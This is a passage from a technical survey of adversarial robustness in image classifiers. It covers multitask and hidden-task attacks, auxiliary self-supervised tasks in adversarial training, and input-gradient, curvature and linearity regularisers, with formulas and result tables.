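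Mao and colleagues' results probably overstate how hard it is to fool several tasks together. Their theorem and their multitask tests both use the plain joint loss, which is the sum of the task losses, but an attacker who wants every task to fail can maximise something else. On the fully shared NYUv2 network, PGD on the plain joint loss lowered average performance by 59%, while the balanced attack lowered it by 89%. Adversarial training helped much more than any choice of sharing. When Zhang and colleagues trained the shared network on examples from the balanced attack, that attack lowered performance by 17% instead of 89%.

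*Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to attacking a task that the attacker cannot see. Its example is a face-recognition gate that secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. The attacker has the backbone but no labels for the hidden task and no access to its decoder. This is realistic when a developer uses a public pretrained network without changing it. Unlike most of the work above, the experiments are on classification, using yes-or-no face attributes from CelebA and clothing types from DeepFashion.

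The attack uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on something else. The attacker makes a copy B′ of the backbone B and trains it further on the visible tasks only, so that features useful only to the hidden task fade. For an image x, the difference Δ = B′(x) − B(x) shows which way the features move as the network forgets. The attacker then looks for a small perturbation δ that pushes the original backbone's features a long way in that direction, by minimising

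‖B(x + δ) − (B(x) + βΔ)‖₂ + γ · (loss on the visible tasks)

Here β sets how far to push, and the γ term keeps the visible tasks working. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, β = 20 and γ = 1, accuracy on the hidden task, deciding whether a person is smiling, fell from 92.11% to 30.59%. Since the question has two answers, a score this low means the attack flipped most of the predictions. Accuracy on the visible attributes was 99.82%, higher than on clean images, probably in large part because the γ term rewards perturbations that make the visible answers correct. When the attacker could query only the visible decoders, accuracy on the hidden smiling task still fell to 22.89%.

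Zhe and colleagues report that, even without the forgetting step, ordinary attacks on the visible attributes reduced hidden-task accuracy on CelebA from 81–98% on clean images to 52–76%. An operator therefore cannot assume that one task will stay reliable when another fails, or that the hidden tasks are safe because the visible ones work. Zhe and colleagues did not compare a multitask classifier with a single-task one on the same public backbone, so their experiments do not show that the multitask classifier is easier to attack.

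### How much of the claim stands

The mathematics behind the original claim is correct under its assumptions. If task gradients are similar in size and not strongly correlated, a small ℓ2 perturbation cannot raise the average loss of many tasks as much as it could raise the loss of one. This benefits systems that fail only when most of their outputs are wrong at once, although balanced attacks make the benefit smaller than the first experiments suggested.

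An image classifier usually has only one task that matters, and the theorem does not guarantee any protection in that case, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In these, some auxiliary tasks make some main tasks moderately harder to attack at small perturbation budgets. Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which combinations will work, and the benefit often disappears at a budget of 8/255, in larger networks or under Auto-PGD. Even when an auxiliary task helps, the network performs far worse under attack than on clean images. With larger backbones, most of the added tasks did harm, which does not fit the broader suggestion that networks are vulnerable because they learn too few tasks.

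The finding that extra tasks can improve adversarial training is more durable. Mao and colleagues showed this on one dataset, and they gave the multitask network more training. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* provides related theory. It bounds the adversarial error on a new task when a simple predictor for that task uses features learned from several earlier tasks. It too relies on adversarial training to make the shared features robust.

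## Which auxiliary tasks strengthen the adversarial training of a classifier?

Most experiments that combine auxiliary tasks with adversarial training use self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. Rotation prediction is the simplest of these.

### Rotation prediction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output, or head, which reads the same final features as the classifier and chooses between 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each training step has four parts:

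1. Ten steps of PGD look for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that raises the sum of the classification loss and the rotation loss.
2. The classifier predicts the class of the perturbed image x′.
3. The program turns x′ to all four orientations, and the rotation head predicts the angle of each copy.
4. The optimiser updates the shared layers and both heads to lower the combined loss.

The combined loss is

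L = CE(y, f(x′)) + λ · ¼ · Σᵣ CE(r, h(Rᵣx′))

where CE is the cross-entropy, f is the classifier, h is the rotation head, Rᵣ turns the image by the angle r, and λ is 0.5. In the tests, the attacker targets only the classifier.

Adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. The result was the same with 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, was no more effective than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. The paper predates AutoAttack, so its evidence for the 5.6-point gain comes from PGD and SPSA.

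The gain also depends on the baseline. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. Adding rotation prediction to TRADES raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. The combination beat ordinary adversarial training by 7.79 points, so TRADES alone beat it by about 6.6 points, more than adding rotation prediction to ordinary adversarial training did.

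Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the rotation task helps because it forces the network to learn shape. A zebra's stripes may be enough to identify the animal, but not to tell whether it is upside down. They did not test this directly. They did find that robustness was similar when PGD ignored the rotation head during training, so the rotation loss seems to matter more than the change to the attack.

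Another comparison left out adversarial training and measured accuracy on images corrupted by fog, blur and similar effects. Rotation prediction raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%, whereas adding rotated images to the training data with their ordinary class labels lowered it to 63.7%. For corruptions, at least, the benefit came from predicting the angle rather than from seeing more orientations.

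### Robust pre-training

A network can also learn the self-supervised task first and the main task afterwards. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10 images without their class labels, then fine-tuned them with the labels. They used three tasks: rotation prediction, a jigsaw puzzle in which the network predicts how the pieces of an image were rearranged, and Selfie, in which the network picks the right patch to fill a gap. In adversarial pre-training, PGD perturbs the images to raise the loss on the self-supervised task. The classifier, a ResNet-50, then starts with the pre-trained weights in its first three blocks and random weights in the remaining layers.

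The table gives results after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. The attack is PGD with 20 steps at 8/255.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
| Selfie, ordinary | 85.56% | 50.42% | 60 |
| Selfie, adversarial | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Rotation, ordinary | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Rotation, adversarial | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
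| Jigsaw, ordinary | 85.18% | 50.94% | 46 |
| Jigsaw, adversarial | 84.50% | 49.61% | 48 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary self-supervised pre-training did about as well as adversarial pre-training. It gave slightly higher robust accuracy for rotation and jigsaw, and it cut the number of fine-tuning epochs by a similar amount. The paper emphasises the best result from adversarial pre-training, a gain of 3.83 points with Selfie, but attacking the self-supervised task during pre-training seems to add very little to the gain from the task itself.

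Adversarial fine-tuning was essential for robustness. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole adversarially pre-trained network on clean images, robust accuracy fell to 0%. When they froze the pre-trained layers and trained only the rest on clean images, robust accuracy was between 2.68% and 18.22%.

Adversarial pre-training on rotations followed by adversarial fine-tuning gave 1.97 points higher clean accuracy than the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues, but 0.74 points lower accuracy under PGD. It did better by 1.03 to 6.53 points against all twelve attacks of types that neither network had trained on.

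Chen and colleagues also pre-trained one network on all three tasks at once. They added a regulariser that pushes the tasks' input gradients towards right angles to each other, so that no single perturbation can easily harm all the tasks. After fine-tuning, this network had 52.22% robust accuracy, against 49.53% without the regulariser, but its clean accuracy was only 83.00%. Averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks worked better, with 54.64% robust and 86.04% clean accuracy, but required three times as much computation to classify each image.

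### Adversarial contrastive learning

Contrastive learning is another self-supervised task. The network receives two altered copies of a photograph, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar features while giving other photographs different ones. SimCLR, the version behind most of this work, minimises

ℓ = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z and z⁺ are the feature vectors of the two copies, and the sum runs over z⁺ and the feature vectors of the copies of other photographs. The function s is cosine similarity, and the constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

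Contrastive learning doesn't make a network robust by itself. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features with SimCLR, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.95% to 4.41% under AutoAttack. Contrastive models also lost a larger share of their accuracy than supervised ones.

Adversarial contrastive learning uses an attack that needs no class labels. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduces RoCL, which perturbs one copy of a photograph to raise the contrastive loss, so that the network confuses it with other photographs. Training then pulls the features of the perturbed copy back towards those of the clean copies.

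Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL. For each photograph, it makes two altered copies x₁ and x₂, runs five steps of PGD to find perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ that push their features apart, and minimises

ℓ(x₁, x₂) + ℓ(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂)

The network processes clean and perturbed pairs with the same weights, except in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard range. These layers have separate weights because clean and perturbed images have different feature statistics, and mixing them harms accuracy on both. After 1,000 epochs of this training, Jiang and colleagues attach a classifier and fine-tune the network for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss.

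On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ACL raised clean accuracy from 79.90% to 82.19% and accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 52.82%, compared with the same fine-tuning from random weights. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.07% to 28.33%. The gain was smaller on a much wider network, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

Pre-training helped most when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of only 1% of the training images and added ACL pre-training to a leading semi-supervised form of adversarial training, which also learns from the unlabelled images. This raised accuracy under PGD from 30.46% to 50.67%. With 10% of the labels, it rose from 50.43% to 51.09%.

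#### Results under AutoAttack

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the missing AutoAttack results for several of these methods and for its own method, AdvCL. AdvCL attacks the original photograph instead of a cropped copy and adds a version that contains only fine detail. It also clusters the training images and uses the cluster numbers as substitute class labels.

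The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Full fine-tuning trains the whole network on adversarial examples. Linear fine-tuning freezes the features and trains only a final linear layer on clean images.

| Pre-training | Clean, full | PGD, full | AutoAttack, full | PGD, linear | AutoAttack, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.86% | 49.89% | 46.19% | 44.40% | 42.22% |
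| Chen and colleagues, three tasks | 81.19% | 51.52% | 48.13% | 18.22% | 16.07% |
| RoCL | 81.01% | 51.35% | 47.88% | 39.54% | 28.38% |
| ACL | 82.19% | 52.82% | 49.27% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 83.62% | 52.77% | 49.77% | 50.45% | 42.57% |

With full fine-tuning, gains of 1.7 to 3.6 points remain under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy also rises. These results are the best evidence that a self-supervised task can strengthen adversarial training.

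The linear results are weaker. AdvCL led supervised training by six points under PGD but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack, and RoCL scored 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The gains also depend on the data. When Fan and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and then fully fine-tuned on STL-10, AdvCL beat supervised pre-training by 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but RoCL and ACL did worse than supervised pre-training.

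#### The trouble with heavy cropping

Contrastive learning needs strong alterations, because if the two copies of a photograph look almost the same, the network can match them without learning much about the object. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that these alterations harm robustness. The statistical distance between the altered training images and the ordinary test images was six times as large as in supervised adversarial training. Some crops were entirely black or white, so images from different classes became identical and no classifier could separate them.

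Halving the strength of the alterations gave 41.79% robust accuracy, still below the 46.23% of supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues therefore start at full strength, so that the network learns useful features, and weaken the alterations in steps during training. At the same time, they shift weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. In a short final stage, they group the images into clusters and train the network adversarially, using the cluster numbers as labels.

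The complete method, DynACL++, reached 46.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 37.62% for ACL. Its lead of about 0.2 points over supervised adversarial training is too small to be meaningful, but matching supervised training without human labels for pre-training is an advance. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest the same problem with crops. In their linear tests, attacking the full photograph instead of the crops raised accuracy under PGD from 43.51% to 50.19%.

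More recent work applies the same approach to other contrastive methods. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses EMP-SSL, which combines features from many crops of one image. Ordinary EMP-SSL and SimCLR were both vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so the study added adversarial training and perturbed each crop separately.

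### Guided Adversarial Training

Guided Adversarial Training (*GAT*) differs from these methods in how it balances the tasks. It adds a regulariser that compares the gradients of different tasks and sets the weight of every loss automatically. It uses both self-supervised tasks and tasks with human labels. The extra heads are no longer needed after training.

For the main CIFAR-10 tests, the classifier was a ResNet-50 with a separate head for each auxiliary task. One task was rotation prediction and another was a jigsaw puzzle with 16 pieces. A third task, called Macro, was to say whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. Each training step works as follows:

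1. The program applies the rotation or jigsaw transformation to the batch, if the auxiliary task requires one.
2. Ten steps of PGD look for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that raises the loss of the main task only.
3. The network computes the losses of every task on the clean and the perturbed images, as well as the regulariser.
4. An algorithm chooses the weight of each loss.
5. The optimiser updates the network using the weighted sum.

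Since only the main task needs protection, the attack ignores the auxiliary heads and does not have to split its budget between tasks.

#### The regulariser

For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ at an angle φ, the regulariser is

(1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

If the gradients have the same length, this simplifies to (1 − cos φ)². It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and close to 4 when they are nearly opposite. Minimising it pushes the tasks' gradients to align. *GAT* calls this quantity a curvature measure, although it contains only first derivatives. Across a set of adversarially trained models, it had a correlation of −0.86 with robust accuracy, so networks whose task gradients were more closely aligned tended to be more robust.

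This is the reverse of the regulariser that Chen and colleagues used in pre-training, which rewards gradients at right angles. Both papers report gains, possibly because their goals differ. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop one perturbation from harming several tasks, whereas GAT protects a single task and may benefit when the auxiliary task shifts the shared features in a useful direction. Neither paper tests the other's regulariser, so this explanation is a guess.

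#### Choosing the weights

GAT sets the weights with the multi-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA. Let g₁, …, gₙ now stand for the gradients of the n losses with respect to the shared weights of the network. MGDA looks for non-negative numbers α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1 and minimise

‖α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ‖²

A small step against the resulting vector lowers every loss, unless the vector is zero. In that case, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step can improve all the losses at once.

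Suppose two losses have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives the first loss a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, so both fall at the same rate. MGDA does not distinguish the main task from auxiliary tasks, so there is a risk that an auxiliary loss with a small gradient will receive most of the weight.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows results for the ResNet-50 at 8/255, with ten steps of PGD.

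| Auxiliary task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Jigsaw | 43.99% | 32.95% | 29.63% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 13.82% |
| Macro | 73.70% | 48.38% | 32.54% |
| Rotation and Macro | – | 56.21% | – |

*GAT* leads with the 56.21%, but that figure comes from ten steps of PGD, and the paper gives no AutoAttack result for this pair of tasks. There is reason to doubt that the gain would hold under AutoAttack. Using rotation alone halved accuracy under AutoAttack, and accuracy with Macro was 16 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. By comparison, fully fine-tuned networks lost less than four points in tests by Fan and colleagues. Ghamizi and colleagues had already found that reweighting tasks protects a network far better against ordinary PGD than against Auto-PGD.

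The jigsaw result under AutoAttack is also inconsistent. *GAT* reports 23.00% accuracy for that network under Auto-PGD alone. Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than 23.00% on the same network and images.

Macro is the only task with a credible gain under AutoAttack, but that gain did not carry over to a larger network. On a Wide ResNet-28-10, Macro raised accuracy under PGD from 42.52% to 46.6% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 36.29% to 34.44%.

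The baselines are also weak. Chen and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training reached 47.22% accuracy against 20-step PGD, eight points more than the *GAT* baseline reached against ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the supervised ResNet-18 of Fan and colleagues reached 46.19%, compared with 32.54% for GAT, which used a larger network.

*GAT* reports that the Macro task beat rival methods by 3.14 to 26.4 points under PGD. But its clean and robust accuracies for TRADES and for a faster form of adversarial training are the same as those it reports elsewhere for these methods combined with Macro. The row for Hendrycks and colleagues matches the results for Macro with an attack on both tasks, not those for rotation prediction. At least three of the comparisons may therefore not be with the methods named.

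*GAT* also presents auxiliary tasks as a way to compensate for scarce data. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, adding the rotation task raised accuracy under PGD from 12.46% to 39.2%. But under AutoAttack, accuracy was 14.27% for the single-task network, 11.56% with rotation and 15.00% with the macro task, a gain of less than one point. The single-task accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so the two tests probably used different networks.

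#### Results on chest X-rays

The other prominent result comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the auxiliary task was to predict the patient's gender. The measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with atelectasis than to one without it. Guessing gives 50%. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the AUC rose from 50.00% to 83.00% with the auxiliary task.

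The single-task network had an AUC of only 58.76% on clean images, so it had barely learned to detect the disease. With the auxiliary task, the clean AUC was 83.35%, almost the same as under attack. Most of the improvement under attack is therefore not a gain in robustness in the usual sense.

The attack also looks unreliable. In 7 of the 21 combinations that *GAT* tested, including those without an auxiliary task, the AUC was higher under attack than on clean images. A working attack lowers the scores of diseased images and raises those of healthy ones, so it can only reduce the AUC. The paper reports no AutoAttack results for CheXpert. Using gender as an auxiliary task did not help consistently either. For edema (fluid in the lungs), it lowered the AUC under attack from 55.69% to 31.46%.

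#### Separating the task, the regulariser and the weights

The ablations for the Macro task show how much each part of GAT contributes under PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary task | 74.49% | 39.09% |
| Full GAT | 73.70% | 48.38% |
| Without the regulariser | 83.47% | 44.34% |
| Equal weights | 77.49% | 38.24% |
| Weights from IMTL, another balancing method | 69.63% | 48.21% |
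| Attack on both tasks | 75.20% | 36.50% |
| Attack on the auxiliary task only | 83.98% | 41.98% |

The regulariser raised robust accuracy by four points but lowered clean accuracy by almost ten. The weights mattered more, since with equal weights the auxiliary task brought no gain, and a second equal-weight run in the paper gave only 32.16%. IMTL did about as well as MGDA. These ablations all use PGD, so it is unclear how much of each gain is real robustness.

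### Class labels, other datasets and feature objectives

Developers can define some auxiliary tasks, such as Macro, from existing class labels. Macro adds no new information, because the label "cat" already implies "animal", but it changes the training objective by putting extra weight on separating animals from vehicles. It helps less with confusions within a group, such as between cats and dogs.

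BiaMAT, which Saehyung Lee and Hyungyu Lee proposed in 2022, takes its auxiliary task from a second labelled dataset, whose classes need not match those of the main dataset. The network trains adversarially on both. Images that differ too much from the main dataset can do harm, so how BiaMAT uses them depends on the network's confidence.

MOREL (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) adds feature quality as a training objective alongside the usual classification task. It makes the features of clean and perturbed images more similar and groups images of the same class. The method resembles adversarial contrastive learning, but uses class labels to determine which images belong together.

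### When an auxiliary task hurts

An auxiliary task can degrade the images that the main task learns from. GAT trains the classifier on the rotated or scrambled images, which probably explains why clean accuracy fell to 56.51% with rotation and 43.99% with jigsaw. Hendrycks and colleagues rotated the image only for the rotation head and lost just 0.7 points. Two tasks that leave the image intact also did better in *GAT*. Reconstructing the image gave 85.11% clean accuracy and 42.23% under PGD, and predicting a summary of its edge directions gave 83.39% and 44.59%. However, depth estimation also leaves the image intact, and it gave only 0.5% under PGD.

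Some transformations do not suit the data. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) uses self-supervised tasks to repair attacked images. For a similar reason, it uses reconstruction instead of rotation on MNIST.

Tasks that help alone or in one combination can fail in another. Adding jigsaw to Macro lowered GAT's accuracy under PGD from 48.38% to 16.13%, and adding it to rotation and Macro together lowered it from 56.21% to 28.24%. The best weighting also depends on the task. Jigsaw did better with equal weights (40.5%) than with MGDA (32.95%), while Macro did better with MGDA.

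Which task is attacked during training also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Hendrycks and colleagues found little difference between attacking the classifier alone and attacking both heads. In *GAT*, attacking both tasks lowered robust accuracy by 11 to 16 points compared with attacking the main task alone. Attacking only the auxiliary task worked tolerably for Macro, which overlaps with the main task, but accuracy under PGD was 12.22% with rotation and 1.64% with jigsaw.

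## What is gained by penalising a network's sensitivity to its input?

Auxiliary tasks affect a network's sensitivity to its pixels only indirectly, whereas a regulariser can reduce it directly. By the first-order estimate, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. One can therefore train the network to keep this gradient small, by minimising

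L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm should be the dual of the one that limits the attacker, such as ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. Some versions leave out the square. The method uses only unmodified training images and does not search for adversarial examples, so it costs less than adversarial training.

### Double backpropagation

To train on this objective, the optimiser needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so differentiating it again gives second derivatives. For the squared ℓ2 norm and a single weight θⱼ,

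∂‖∇ₓL‖² / ∂θⱼ = 2 · Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂²L / ∂θⱼ∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the pixel values. The last factor is the amount by which a change in the weight θⱼ would alter the network's sensitivity to pixel value i. A network with millions of weights and 3,072 inputs has billions of these factors, but the software never has to list them. It runs backpropagation once to get the input gradient, keeps a record of every operation, and then runs backpropagation again through that record. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this procedure in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation. They wanted better accuracy on new images, not protection from attacks.

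### When a small gradient misleads

The penalty acts on the gradient at the training image, but an attacker moves away from that image. In an example with only two pixel values, the attacker changes them by a and b, each at most 0.03 in size (just under 8/255). The table compares three networks that all have a loss of 0.2 on the original image, which means they give the correct label a probability of 82%.

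| Network | Loss near the image | Gradient at the image | Highest loss within the budget | Probability of the correct label there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 3(a + b) | (3, 3) | 0.38 | 68% |
| B | 0.2 + 250(a + b)² | (0, 0) | 1.10 | 33% |
| C | 0.2 + 25 · max(0, a + b − 0.024) | (0, 0) | 1.10 | 33% |

Network A is the most robust of the three, although it is the only one with a nonzero gradient to penalise. FGSM would leave the image unchanged on B and C, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero, so both would look perfectly robust.

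The loss of network B curves upwards, so a penalty on its second derivatives would detect the problem. The loss of network C is flat around the image and then rises steeply after a kink. Such kinks are common in networks built with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The second derivatives of C's loss at the image are also zero, so one can detect the steep rise only by comparing the loss at the image with the loss at a point some distance away.

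Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a condition. Let ℓ₀ be a loss below which the network is always correct, and let ω(ε) be the most by which the true loss can exceed its linear prediction within the budget. No perturbation of size ε can change the label if

(ℓ₀ − L(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓL(x)‖ ≥ ε

With two classes, ℓ₀ is about 0.69. For network A, ω is 0 and the left side is 0.49/6, or 0.08, so the label is safe. For B and C, ω is 0.9, so the numerator is negative and the condition fails however small the gradient is. The formula also shows why dividing all the class scores by a large constant can make a network seem robust without making it so. The division shrinks the gradient, but it also shrinks the gap ℓ₀ − L(x). For real networks, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω by sampling, so their numbers are not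 guarantees over the whole neighbourhood.

### The early evidence

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave double backpropagation its first serious test as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. Against FGSM examples made on other networks, the gradient penalty did about as well as adversarial training, and generally better when the perturbations were large. Many of the images that fooled the penalised networks had been altered enough that they also looked to people like the wrong class.

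These tests were weak by later standards. The baseline was adversarial training with FGSM, which gives little protection against PGD. The accuracy comparisons relied on one-step attacks, and the best results came from transferred examples. When Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked the penalised networks directly, they found that these networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". They had also chosen λ by how well the networks performed against transferred FGSM examples.

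A related line of work penalises the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each class score changes with each pixel value. Daniel Jakubovitz and Raja Giryes proposed this as a defence in 2018. For the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p − y is nearly zero, and the loss gradient is tiny even if J is large. A network can therefore satisfy the loss-gradient penalty partly by becoming more confident. A penalty on the sum of the squared entries of J closes that loophole, but computing it exactly takes a backward pass for every class.

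#### A cheaper penalty

Finlay and Oberman wanted a penalty that would scale to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference:

‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is the gradient scaled to length 1, or the signs of its entries for ℓ∞ attacks, and h is a small step. One ordinary backward pass finds d. The program then treats d as fixed, so a second ordinary pass is enough to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also has the benefit of penalising some of the curvature that the exact gradient does not capture, because the formula uses the loss at a second point.

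The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 images under ℓ∞ attacks. For each image they ran four attacks, including one that did not use gradients, and kept the best result.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
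| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |

At 2/255, the network with the stronger penalty came within two points of the best adversarially trained network and took less than half as long to train. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. At 8/255, this figure holds for the network adversarially trained for 2/255, but the one trained for 8/255 led by almost 13 points, though it lost seven points of clean accuracy.

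The ImageNet networks took about 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. This was a real advance, since adversarial training on ImageNet then required dozens or hundreds of processors. The protection was modest. Against attacks of size 2/255, the stronger penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 accuracy was only 4.1%. These figures may understate what the method could do, because the penalty used the ℓ2 norm, which does not match an ℓ∞ attack. Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet.

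#### A stricter re-test

Lee and Chandrakasan compared several regularisers on a wide CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255, using versions of FGSM and PGD that correct for common causes of gradient masking. The network with an input-gradient penalty had 12.80% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 12.79% under the corrected version, so its robustness was small but real. Adversarial training gave 64.82% under the corrected attack, although clean accuracy was lower, at 82.67% against 89.75%. Finlay and Oberman's network did far better than Lee and Chandrakasan's penalised network at twice the budget. They used the ℓ1 norm and a finite step, but the penalty's strength may also have differed, so the comparison does not show which choice mattered.

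By 2020, penalising input sensitivity was seen as a substitute for adversarial training that needed less compute but worked less well. It had looked competitive mainly against weak attacks, small perturbation budgets or weak baselines.

### Penalising curvature: CURE

One way to deal with network B is to penalise curvature explicitly. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first studied how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They measured its curvature with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature in different directions, and the large ones shrank dramatically after a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning.

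They also worked out how curvature affects robustness when the loss is close to quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The smallest successful perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

As g approaches zero, this becomes √(2c/ν). For network B, c is 0.49 and ν is 1,000, so a perturbation of length 0.031 suffices. Shrinking the gradient further would not increase this length, but cutting the curvature ν by a factor of 100 would make it ten times as large.

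Penalising every eigenvalue would be expensive. But only a few are large, and the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Their method, CURE, therefore measures how much the gradient changes over a short step of length h in one direction z, the normalised sign of the gradient. It minimises

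L(x) + γ · ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

The finite step matters for ReLU networks because the second derivatives of their class scores are zero except at the kinks. Updating the weights still requires double backpropagation, since the penalty contains input gradients.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

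| Training | ResNet-18, clean | Wide ResNet, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | Wide ResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE never trains on adversarial examples, so the rise in accuracy under attack from 0% to about 40% is good evidence that lower curvature causes much of the benefit of adversarial training. Lower curvature does not explain all of the benefit, since CURE was four to seven points behind adversarial training. For the wide network, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA was less effective than PGD, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking.

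### Penalising departures from linearity: LLR

CURE checks one direction, and the loss may bend in another. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the worst departure from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

This quantity is 0 for network A and 0.9 for both B and C. From the definition it follows that

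| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

for every allowed δ. If both terms on the right are small, the attacker cannot raise the loss much. The local linearity regulariser, or LLR, penalises both, by minimising

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ* · ∇ₓL(x) |

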